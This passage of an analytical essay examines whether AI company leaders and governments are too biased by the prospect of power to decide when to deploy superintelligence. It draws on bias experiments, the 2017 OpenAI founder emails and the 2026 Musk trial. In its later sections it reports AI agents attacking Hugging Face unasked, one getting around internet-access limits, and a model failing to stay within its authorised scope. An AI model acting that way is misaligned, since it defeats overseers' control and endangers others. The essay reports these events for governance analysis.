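*Bribing the Self* (2020), by Uri Gneezy, Silvia Saccardo, Marta Serra-Garcia and Roel van Veldhuizen, separates greed from self-deception. Participants advised a client on a choice of investments and received a commission for recommending one of them. Some learned about the commission before evaluating the options, and others only afterwards. The commission was the same, so greed alone would have led both groups to recommend that investment equally often, but those who knew from the start recommended it more often. People seem to find it harder to persuade themselves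 that an option is better once they have judged it to be worse.

Practising lawyers make similar mistakes with real money. Stark and Milyavsky describe a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which litigants and their lawyers often turned down settlement offers that were better than what they later got at trial. Plaintiffs did so in 61 per cent of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants did so in only 24 per cent, but their average mistake cost $1.14 million. Lawyers with more years of experience did no better. The figures show that expertise and high stakes are not enough to prevent expensive errors, but they can't isolate the effect of taking a side, because disputes reach trial when somebody is unusually optimistic and because lawyers partly choose whom they represent.

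This kind of overconfidence can also make people less careful. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a model in which companies with self-serving beliefs expect the court to take their side if they are sued over an accident, so they spend less on prevention and have more accidents. This is a mathematical model rather than an experiment, but the same reasoning applies to anyone who is too confident of being vindicated later.

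### Why ambiguous evidence gives bias more room

The researchers chose a rich and ambiguous case, a collision in Texas, because they expected it to produce more bias. If the collision had been filmed, the two sides could hardly have disagreed about who caused it. Without film, a reader has to decide which facts matter, which witness to believe and how much weight to give each argument. Each of these choices can be reasonable by itself even when they all favour the same side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) attributes the bias to this kind of selective evaluation.

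Suppose a system behaves well in 97 of 100 safety tests and does something alarming in the other three. A team that wants to launch may look for faults in those three tests, and may find some, because most tests have faults. It is less likely to ask whether the system passed any of the 97 for the wrong reasons. Everything the team reports could be true, and the final count would still be too favourable. If tests are as imprecise as Bostrom supposes, this uneven checking could easily decide the result.

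Bias can also enter through the choice of a standard of comparison. Babcock and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants were told that one person had worked seven hours and received $25, while another had worked ten hours. On average, participants thought the ten-hour worker deserved $35.24 when they imagined being that worker, but $30.29 when it was somebody else. Both figures are defensible, because you can pay people by the hour or pay them more equally. Similarly, a leader deciding whether her system is ready to deploy could compare it with a strict safety standard, with the system her company deployed last year, or with what she imagines a careless rival is about to do.

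People can also distort evidence while gathering it. Autor's notes describe an experiment on police interrogation in which some students committed a mock theft and others were innocent. The interrogators were told either that most suspects were guilty or that most were innocent, and this expectation affected their conclusions. They reported putting more pressure on the innocent suspects than on the guilty ones. Outside observers who listened to the tapes judged 40 per cent of suspects guilty when the interrogator had expected guilt and 30 per cent when he had expected innocence. This difference could be chance, but it suggests a problem for any outside reviewer who sees only evidence that an interested party has collected.

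### People see the bias in others

Babcock and Loewenstein warned some of their participants about self-serving bias before they negotiated. The warning changed neither the size of the bias nor how often people settled. Participants who were warned expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

People tend to notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. Emily Pronin, whose experiments established it, explains that people judge their own bias by looking inward, where they find that they were trying to be fair, but judge other people's bias by what those people concluded and stood to gain. Motivated reasoning mostly happens unnoticed, so looking inward is a poor way to detect it. A leader's sincere assurance that the power on offer has not affected her judgement is therefore weak evidence, although it may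 well be true.

The blind spot could also make a race worse. A leader who notices her rivals' motives for cutting corners, but not her own, will trust her own safety work more than theirs. Several competitors can do this at once, and Tan's "saviour premium" would then influence each of them.

### Which debiasing methods helped?

Asking people to be neutral seems to do very little. Spamann showed half the students in two of his classes a message reminding them that they had been advocates and that he now wanted the opinion of "a neutral, sober observer". The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the message and 31 among those who did not. With so few students, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the message may also have had a moderate benefit.

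Paying people to be accurate has also had disappointing results. In *Role Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glockner (2014) studied people in the roles of prosecutor and defence counsel. Stark and Milyavsky report that offering them 100 euros for correctly predicting the court's ruling did not reduce their bias. An incentive may not help people correct an error they don't know they are making.

Listing the weaknesses in one's own case has worked better. In Babcock and colleagues' experiment, it cut the gap in predictions by more than three-quarters. That estimate is imprecise, as the data are compatible with a remaining gap of anywhere from zero to about $16,000. However, Stark and Milyavsky found that the exercise also removed the gap in predictions among law students. It did not narrow the gap in the students' views on fairness, which remained at $15,684. Researchers who tried a similar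 exercise with practising lawyers on real cases found no benefit, and suggested that people with more invested in the outcome may be harder to debias. Landeo's review concludes that self-serving bias generally persists despite experience and attempts to correct it.

The difference between predictions and fairness corresponds loosely to the two distortions in the last section. A leader who has to write down every way her system might fail may well estimate the probability of success more accurately. There is much less reason to hope that the exercise would change her mind about what risk is worth taking or who deserves to control the system afterwards.

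Breaking a judgement into parts may also help. Spamann cites a 2018 study by Mark Schweizer, who asked participants to estimate each probability in a calculation separately and then showed them the result. This eliminated the bias, perhaps because it is harder to steer towards a conclusion when you have to commit to each step before seeing the result. Neither Schweizer's participants nor Babcock's were lawyers, so these methods worked on people with little practice in arguing a side.

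The most effective method was to let people read the evidence before they knew which side they were on. But Babcock and colleagues note that in real car accidents, the people involved know from the start who hit whom. The head of an AI company likewise knows from the start who will control its system. The company could still set the passing mark for a safety test before anyone sees the results, and show those results to people who don't know which system produced them. Both steps would leave less room for interpretation without requiring anyone to become impartial.

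### Does power itself distort judgement?

The experiments described above all gave people a side or a payment. Other researchers have tested whether having power makes people more optimistic. They usually create a feeling of power by asking participants to write about a time they had power over somebody. A comparison group writes about a time somebody had power over them. Psychologists call this method priming.

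*Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), by Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky, reports five studies. People who felt powerful, whether by temperament or because of a priming exercise, saw less danger in risky situations and were more willing to take risks. In a face-to-face negotiation, for example, they revealed more about what they wanted, which gives the other side a chance to exploit them. Their analysis suggests that these people took more risks because they were optimistic about the dangers, rather than because they were more confident in their abilities. If this holds for leaders, power could make them underestimate risks as well as accept more of them.

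Nathanael Fast and colleagues found in *Illusory Control* (2009) that people who felt powerful believed they could influence things nobody can, such as the roll of a die. This happened both when people merely remembered having power and when the experimenters made them managers over subordinates. Their *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012) described five more experiments, which linked power to overconfidence that cost participants money. The link disappeared when the experimenters made powerful people feel incompetent, so a powerful position may not produce overconfidence without the feeling of mastery that usually comes with it.

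These findings are uncertain, because most of the samples were modest and psychologists have since learned to be wary of effects that depend on a few minutes of writing. If the findings hold up, they are worrying, because an illusion of control is especially dangerous in someone deciding whether they can control a superintelligence.

Direct replications in this area have given little support to the original findings. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a large project led by Charles Ebersole, retested ten published findings at about twenty universities and online. One was that people who remember having power become worse at seeing another person's point of view, and the project found no clear sign of this. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) tested a related claim, that standing or sitting in an expansive posture makes people feel powerful and take more risks. Their study had 200 participants, compared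 with 42 in the original. Participants in expansive postures reported feeling more powerful but took no more risks than the others.

Neither project repeated the experiments of Anderson, Galinsky and Fast, so neither refutes them, but both projects weaken the case for believing any single result from this kind of exercise. I would put more weight on experiments that gave people an actual position over others, although an hour as a pretend manager is very different from ten years in charge of a company. Real power may distort judgement in ways that no priming experiment includes. For example, subordinates may stop bringing bad news, and a leader who rarely hears an objection can become overconfident without any change in her psychology.

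### Being changed by power, wanting it, and being chosen for it

"Power corrupts" can mean that holding power changes people. It can also mean, more loosely, that the prospect of power changes people, or that those who most want power are most likely to get it. The evidence and the remedies differ between these claims.

The studies by Anderson, Galinsky and Fast concern the first claim, which applies to leaders who already run a large company or a government and might therefore be overconfident when judging readiness. If the claim is true, ensuring that leaders gain no power from this one decision would not help much, because the power they already hold would have made them overconfident. Rotating people through the job might help more.

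The prospect of power matters more for the decision to deploy than the experience of holding it, since nobody has yet held the power that a superintelligence could give. The evidence on this is indirect. In experiments with commissions and court awards, law students and advisers leaned towards whatever they stood to gain from, or had simply been asked to defend, before they had gained anything. The prospect of power probably has a similar effect, but these experiments don't measure how strong it would be. It could be stronger, because people might want power much more than money. It could also be weaker, because most cultures warn people about ambition, which might make them more suspicious of their own motives.

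Selection could produce the same pattern without changing anybody. Suppose one candidate in ten has a strong appetite for power, and such people are three times as likely as others to reach the top of an organisation. They will then hold a quarter of the top posts. If a second round of selection is equally strong, for instance because only the most aggressive companies get close to a superintelligence, they will hold half. These numbers are invented, but they show how a moderate advantage at each stage can make an uncommon trait common among the few people who decide.

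Some evidence suggests that organisations reward some traits that impair this kind of judgement. In *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012), Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that overconfident people gained higher status in groups because others took their confidence for competence. Stark and Milyavsky found that bias was stronger in students with a high "need for closure", a preference for a definite answer over ambiguity. Such people can be decisive and committed, which boards of directors tend to like. The need for closure also rises with time pressure and fatigue, and a race to deploy would bring a lot of both. However, it falls when people are accountable to others, and the listing exercise helped these students as much as the others.

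Self-selection also matters, because the most worried people tend not to build such systems. Those in a position to deploy one will therefore mostly be optimists, even if none of them cares about power. Spamann makes the corresponding point about lawyers, whose optimism about their own cases doesn't reveal whether the job made them optimistic, because they partly chose those cases. It is hard to infer the effects of ambition from AI executives' opinions for the same reason. The cause of their optimism affects the remedy, since an optimist with no interest in power would need better evidence, while an ambitious one might need somebody else to make the decision.

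### From ten dollars to a superintelligence

The stakes in these experiments were far smaller than control of a country or a participant's life. In the 1995 experiment, according to Autor, participants received a fixed fee, and the defendant had an extra $10 to bargain with. Every $10,000 in the lawsuit was worth one real dollar, so the judge's award came to $3.06. Babcock and colleagues later used points towards a course grade, which they say made no difference to the results.

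Higher stakes could make judgement more or less biased, because they strengthen both the motive to believe what is convenient and the motive to be right. Someone who will die if she is wrong has more reason to be careful than a student hoping for a one-dollar bonus. The failure of a 100-euro reward is therefore weak evidence of how well the fear of death would work. The California trials suggest that people can still make very costly errors when a lot of their own money is at stake, but those litigants were not risking their lives.

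Small stakes are less of a problem for the narrower claim that it takes very little to bias people. If an hour in a role can split a classroom over how a court will rule, bias doesn't require large rewards or bad character. The experiments are much less useful for predicting how biased a particular leader would be, because the students made their predictions alone and in minutes, while a leader would have months, a staff and technical advisers. These might correct her judgement, or they might give her better arguments for what she already wanted to do. Spamann cites a study of moot court competitions in which law students were also biased towards their own side, even though they had typically spent over 30 hours on the case.

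Professionals have one advantage over students: they can see how their earlier judgements turned out. But Babcock and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A lawyer would have to lose many cases she expected to win before she blamed her own judgement instead of unfair judges. Someone who deploys a superintelligence may have no earlier cases to learn from, and may not get a second chance if she is badly wrong the first time.

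## What does the record show about the leaders of AI companies?

Unlike the students in those experiments, the people who run AI companies could gain a great deal. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. Emails made public in the case show that OpenAI's founders argued in 2017 about who would control a future system more capable than people. OpenAI then had about 55 employees and had just built a program that beat the best players at a video game.

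The founders called this future system AGI, for artificial general intelligence. According to Axios, OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. But the emails leave little doubt that the founders expected AGI to bring immense power.

OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails while defending itself against Musk, so its selection and commentary present its side of the dispute. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the most important exchange from the court documents, and the two texts almost entirely match.

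### The fight for control in 2017

OpenAI was planned from the start as a rival to Google. In May 2015 Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". That November Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. The board would consist of Altman, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders whom the board would elect. So the founders saw, before they had anything to deploy, that someone would need to judge whether it was safe to release, but they planned to hold three of the five seats themselves.

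By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders thought they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and they began negotiating with Musk over a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control and the title of chief executive. A text message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, supports the claim about shares. She wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50 to 60 per cent. OpenAI also says he told the others on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, but it offers no document to support this.

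Musk's email about the board is less blunt than OpenAI's summary, which uses the phrase "absolute control". He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He would appoint four directors and the other founders would hold three seats. The board would then grow to twelve members, or to about sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With sixteen members, his share of the votes would fall to a quarter. However, all but one of the existing directors would have to approve each new director, so any two of Musk's four appointees could have stopped the board from growing and preserved his majority.

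Sutskever and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, nearly accepted Musk's terms. On 20 September they told Musk and Altman, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts", that they had realised this would be a mistake. The terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want that, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him, and they feared he would keep it "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk had also told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. Forethought makes a similar argument, that people lose the power to refuse once AI can replace them.

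Musk was worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Brockman and Sutskever shared that worry, and thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They were objecting to the situation, whatever Musk intended. The National Academies say people should treat conflicts of interest the same way.

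Brockman and Sutskever also wrote in the email that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* treats this as evidence of serious early concerns about Altman, which seems fair. But Brockman and Sutskever also credited him in the same email with standing his ground on long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore it, and their questions do not prove that his motives were bad.

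Brockman and Sutskever were almost as hard on themselves. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had driven their decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because they thought their own shares were good enough. They had not thought seriously about what success would mean for the world because doing so had seemed "so hubristic". This is a rare first-hand account of a financial stake distorting judgement about AGI, in this case by distracting people from a question about power. They had little reason to invent it, although self-criticism can soften a difficult letter.

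Musk replied nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them either to go off on their own or continue OpenAI as a non-profit, and said he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. OpenAI's version gives both replies the same time, but the court's copy dates Altman's to the next morning. Neither reply addressed the questions about power. Musk's anger has an innocent explanation, since he complained that he might be a fool paying for the others to create a start-up. According to a later message quoted in a discussion of *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of the emails, Altman needed ten days away to work out how far he could trust Brockman and Sutskever.

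In January 2018 Musk warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and according to OpenAI he wanted to merge it into Tesla. Brockman replied that it did not matter who won if everyone died, and that OpenAI should make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. He summed this up as "better red than dead". Compton had reasoned similarly about the first atomic test.

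Yet he put these words under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called "our biggest tool". He may have believed what he wrote and also seen that it would help OpenAI compete. In the same email he claimed that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. Judging by Pachocki's warning, nobody had solved it more than eight years later. This kind of confidence produces Tan's saviour premium, an extra reason to go first.

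### What the court decided

The three-week trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriched themselves. OpenAI alleged that Musk had known a for-profit company was possible and was suing because he had failed to get unilateral control. It also accused him of trying to help xAI.

According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), Altman testified that he and the other founders had not thought AGI could be "under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. The 2017 emails support him insofar as they show him resisting Musk's terms. But he testified as a defendant almost nine years later, and AP notes that he had competed with Musk to become chief executive.

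The nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the deadline to sue. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The court therefore made no finding about the founders' motives. A ruling on the merits might not have made one either, because the main questions were whether the founders' communications had created a charitable trust and whether OpenAI's restructuring had violated it. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost*, Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI governance group Future of Life Institute, doubts that love of humanity is driving any of this. "It's power," he says. He may be right, but this is a critic's opinion.

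### Whose control do the leaders fear?

In April 2026, after someone reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman wrote a blog post about the conflicts between AI companies. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as saying that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". In *The Lord of the Rings*, the ring corrupts most of those who touch it. Altman explained that he was comparing it to the idea of "being the one to control AGI", not to AGI itself. He proposed sharing the technology widely and said that OpenAI wanted to be "a voice and a stakeholder, but not to have all the power". Few chief executives have acknowledged the temptation so directly, but research on the bias blind spot suggests that being able to describe a temptation does little to protect someone from it.

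Altman's later warnings were largely about other people. In August he told a podcaster that some people were so nervous about the risks of AI that they wanted to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), by the reporter Mike Wheatley, says this was almost certainly aimed at Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who left OpenAI to co-found that company in 2021. In October, according to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026), Altman rejected the idea that a single San Francisco laboratory should hold the technology and distribute its benefits. OpenAI is also a San Francisco laboratory, but Infostart presents the remark as a disagreement with Anthropic. OpenAI's official position, in *Built for broad benefit*, more broadly opposes concentrating power in any small group of companies, governments or individuals.

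Amodei has sometimes included himself in the problem. He said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. HotNews' *Șeful unei companii de top din Silicon Valley* reports that when the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he replied that no one had. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes a January 2026 essay in which he warned that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

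CBS pressed Amodei further that September, asking whether he would give up the technology to the government. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes his answer. He would consider "the right combination of governments", because one government could abuse the technology as easily as one company could. But he was unsure about "handing over" and preferred some kind of joint oversight. Obsolete objects that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei, who has admitted that nobody elected him, has already made that decision for everyone else.

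The disagreement between the companies sharpened in November 2026. Axios, relying on anonymous sources, reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. It also cited an old product slide describing Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In Business Today's *Should humans hand over decisions to AI?*, Amodei calls it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios' follow-up, says he opposes letting AI govern but distinguishes this from letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different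 in their products.

Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman had said the week before that he and Brockman strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. But Agarwal's *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February he had told Forbes that he eventually wanted an AI to lead OpenAI, and that he "should be the most willing to do that". The two statements can be reconciled, because running a company is different from governing a society, but an AI that ran OpenAI could also decide when the company's next system was ready. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government has the same problem, although he says Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for its AI, Claude, to build successive systems without meaningful human supervision.

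This argument resembles the choice between a genie, an AI that carries out human commands, and a sovereign, an AI that makes decisions itself. A genie would keep humans in control but leave open which humans, and the people running these companies are obvious candidates. A sovereign could take power away from them, or could give it to whoever chose its goals. A power-seeking leader could find reasons to support either option, so his position in this debate is little evidence of what he wants.

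Most of these warnings are about someone else. In 2015 Altman wanted someone to beat Google, and in 2017 Musk feared Hassabis while Brockman and Sutskever feared both Hassabis and Musk. More recently Altman has warned about people who would give up liberty for safety, and Amodei about authoritarian states. Some of these fears may be justified, and business leaders routinely criticise their rivals. Reporters also probably quote attacks more often than self-doubt, so the pattern suggests bias but doesn't prove it.

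Musk wrote in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That may be sensible advice for a start-up, but it is dangerous for someone in a race who is deciding whether there is time for another safety test.

### Pauses, delays and calls to slow down

There is also evidence that these leaders don't simply want power as fast as possible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons include that AI has begun to help build its successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to hosting such evaluators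 without waiting for anyone else.

A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy, but this does not by itself slow the company down. Limits on speed depend on coordination, as Umoh (2026) points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If so, even a very ambitious leader could support it, because she would get a safer system with roughly the same chance of winning.

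A slowdown could even help the companies already in front. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and an agreement to slow down might make catching up even harder. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Critics say that warnings about AI's dangers raise the companies' valuations and invite rules that favour them, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

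Amodei says that his concerns are genuine and that Anthropic has spoken up even when accused of hype or of trying to capture its regulators. His employees' statements support the first claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent, and Axios quotes him as saying the company does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. His remarks are hard to see as advertising. He made them in support of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic and said that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

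In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but says that it sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Amodei also concedes that his strategy of getting competitors to copy Anthropic's safety practices works better if Anthropic is ahead. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but the strategy does give him a public-spirited reason to want the lead. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, though the people who would have to reach that conclusion have the most to lose from it.

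OpenAI's pauses are stronger evidence in one respect, because it stopped work without waiting for its rivals to agree. After the Hugging Face attack, it suspended some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. It released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, so this first pause did not hold the company back for long.

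OpenAI paused again after an agent got around limits on its internet access on 20 September. The Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered training as well as running the most capable models with tools, so OpenAI seems to have given up some of its own use of them. Later that month, according to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

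OpenAI explains its pauses as safety measures, and they must have slowed its work and probably reduced its revenue. It also ruled out selling shares to the public in 2026, citing safety, while Anthropic went ahead. But each decision also protected the company. Another escape could bring lawsuits and stricter regulation. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to contain its experimental systems. OpenAI disputes this.

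A company that withholds a model from the public can still benefit from its power. According to Axios, OpenAI announced in September that it had solved a famous open problem in mathematics with an unreleased model stronger than Astra. The shelved release is also weak evidence of a leader's motives, because a system that exceeds its orders is of little use to the person giving them. An ambitious leader and a public-spirited one would both hold back such a system, and their decisions would start to differ only if the system obeyed.

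Accepting outside limits may be a better test of attachment to power than a voluntary pause, because a company can end its own pause whenever it likes. In his November essay, Amodei calls for laws that would require audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI can improve itself. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states.

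### How much can this evidence prove?

Emails written in 2017 are better evidence of what people thought then than testimony from 2026, and admissions against the writer's own interest are better still. The most reliable part of the record is therefore the letter from Brockman and Sutskever. It is strong evidence that OpenAI's founders already had a serious stake in who controlled AGI, and that two of them did not want the outcome to depend on one man's good intentions. That is enough to establish a conflict of interest, whatever Musk's or Altman's motives were.

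This evidence is not enough to show how much the prospect of power would lower anyone's threshold for deploying a superintelligence. The letter was also a negotiating tactic, and the lawyers who later searched the files wanted documents that would hurt the other side. Meetings where people calmly agreed to share power rarely become court exhibits. Musk's lawsuit also revealed much more about OpenAI than about Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the Chinese laboratories, whose leaders may look better because fewer of their emails are public.

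Leaders choose their public statements with customers, investors, regulators and possible recruits in mind, so what a company does against its own interests deserves more weight. But none of these leaders has yet had to decide whether to deploy a superintelligence. When Musk offered in 2017 to dilute his control, no such system existed, and Brockman and Sutskever doubted that he would still want to give up control once one did.

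## Are governments less conflicted than companies?

If the people running AI companies have too much to gain from deployment, the obvious alternative is to let a government decide. Amodei objected that a single government could abuse the technology just as a company could. His objection needs an answer even though he had his own reasons for raising it, since his company was in a legal fight with the Pentagon at the time.

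One argument that governments are less conflicted than companies is that they face less commercial pressure. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that competitors, shareholders and finite cash reserves all push companies to deploy quickly, and that companies do not bear all the harm when something goes wrong. A president has no shareholders and cannot easily run out of money. Belfield adds that the changes from advanced AI may be so profound that they require democratic consent, which a company cannot obtain.

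Democratic governments also have opponents with legal powers. A legislature can withhold money, a judge can strike down an order and voters can remove the person who gave it. Some of these checks were working in 2026. In August a federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in one of two cases brought by Anthropic, and in November voters elected new Democratic majorities. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that these majorities will investigate what technology companies have done under Trump. But the checks mostly come after a decision, and only when outsiders know about it, and a defence ministry could deploy a system in secret.

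### What officeholders stand to gain

A government's most obvious stake in superintelligence is military, but Katzke and Futerman warn that whoever controlled a system able to defeat any foreign army could also use it at home. A race would force the government to build the system quickly and in secret, so legislators and judges would have little to examine when their scrutiny was most needed.

Governments also face the temptation to use a superintelligence for domestic control. According to Forethought, AI systems loyal to a head of state could make it much easier to surveil and censor people and target political opponents, even if the army never used them. An incumbent with exclusive access to the system could also use it to plan campaigns and look for weaknesses in the constitution.

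Elections are the main safeguard, but they can also give a leader a reason to hurry. In an earlier example, further testing raised a system's probability of success from 0.70 to 0.95. If no foreign rival is close, a leader who was certain to stay in office would wait, however large her private prize B, because she would get the same prize later with better odds. But suppose the testing would run past an election that she has a 60 per cent chance of losing, after which her successor would deploy the tested system. Waiting is then worth 0.38B + 0.5 to her, and deploying now is worth 0.70B − 2, so she hurries if B is more than about 7.8. The prize has to be so large because she still values a success that her successor gets the credit for. If she thought her opponents would misuse the system, a smaller prize would be enough.

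Governments can also depend on the companies they are supposed to judge. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* notes that the Trump administration has bet heavily on data centres for economic growth. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips for those data centres, advises the president on AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The companies depend on the government too, since they want its contracts, and Engadget lists several ways technology firms have tried to please Trump. A government in this position gains if the companies' systems turn out to be ready, though it owns no shares in the companies.

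### The Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb project is the closest historical case. A democratic government built a weapon that a few physicists feared might destroy the world, and decided for itself when to test it and how to use it.

In July 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether the reaction could then spread around the planet. Hans Bethe soon found problems with Teller's assumptions and considered such a reaction practically impossible, but Oppenheimer was worried enough to travel to see Arthur Compton, who ran the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory.

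The answer depended on whether fusing nitrogen would release energy faster than the hot air lost it as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They deliberately exaggerated how readily nitrogen reacts, and the losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the closest point, the losses were about 1.6 times the gains, but no bomb then under consideration could reach the temperatures required. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. They completed the report thirteen months after Trinity, the first test, which had relied on earlier versions of the calculation.

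So the people who assessed the danger all worked for the project, and secrecy prevented outside review. They were right, and they may have set a strict standard. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton for a magazine article in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been above about three in a million. Bethe later insisted that the physicists had ruled the disaster out rather than accepted small odds. Either way, the stake these men had in the bomb does not seem to have made them reckless about the atmosphere. But expert insiders can make mistakes. In 1954 Los Alamos designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium.

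The project's leaders were less careful about the ordinary dangers of the Trinity test. Truman wanted to know whether the bomb worked before he negotiated with Stalin at Potsdam, and Oppenheimer testified at his 1954 security hearing that he had been under "incredible pressure" to test it before the conference. They chose 16 July 1945, the day before the conference opened, although their chief meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had preferred other dates. They went ahead after a night of thunderstorms, despite the risk that rain would bring radioactive fallout down on people living nearby.

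Congress was in no position to object to the atomic bomb project, which eventually cost about $2 billion, because most members voted for it without knowing it existed. *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, describes how Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told three House leaders about the bomb in February 1944 and a few senators that June. They agreed to get the money through without the usual questions. In 1943 Truman, then a senator investigating military waste, started asking about the plutonium works at Hanford but stopped when Stimson asked him to. Truman received his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after becoming president.

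Expecting to answer to Congress later didn't necessarily make officials more cautious either. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the government's war mobilisation office, warned President Roosevelt that if the atomic bomb project failed, it would face "relentless investigation and criticism". The physicist Leo Szilárd later recalled Byrnes telling him that Congress would want to know what it had got for its $2 billion. An official who expects that question has a reason to want the bomb to work, and perhaps to want the public to see it work.

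### When the rival dropped out

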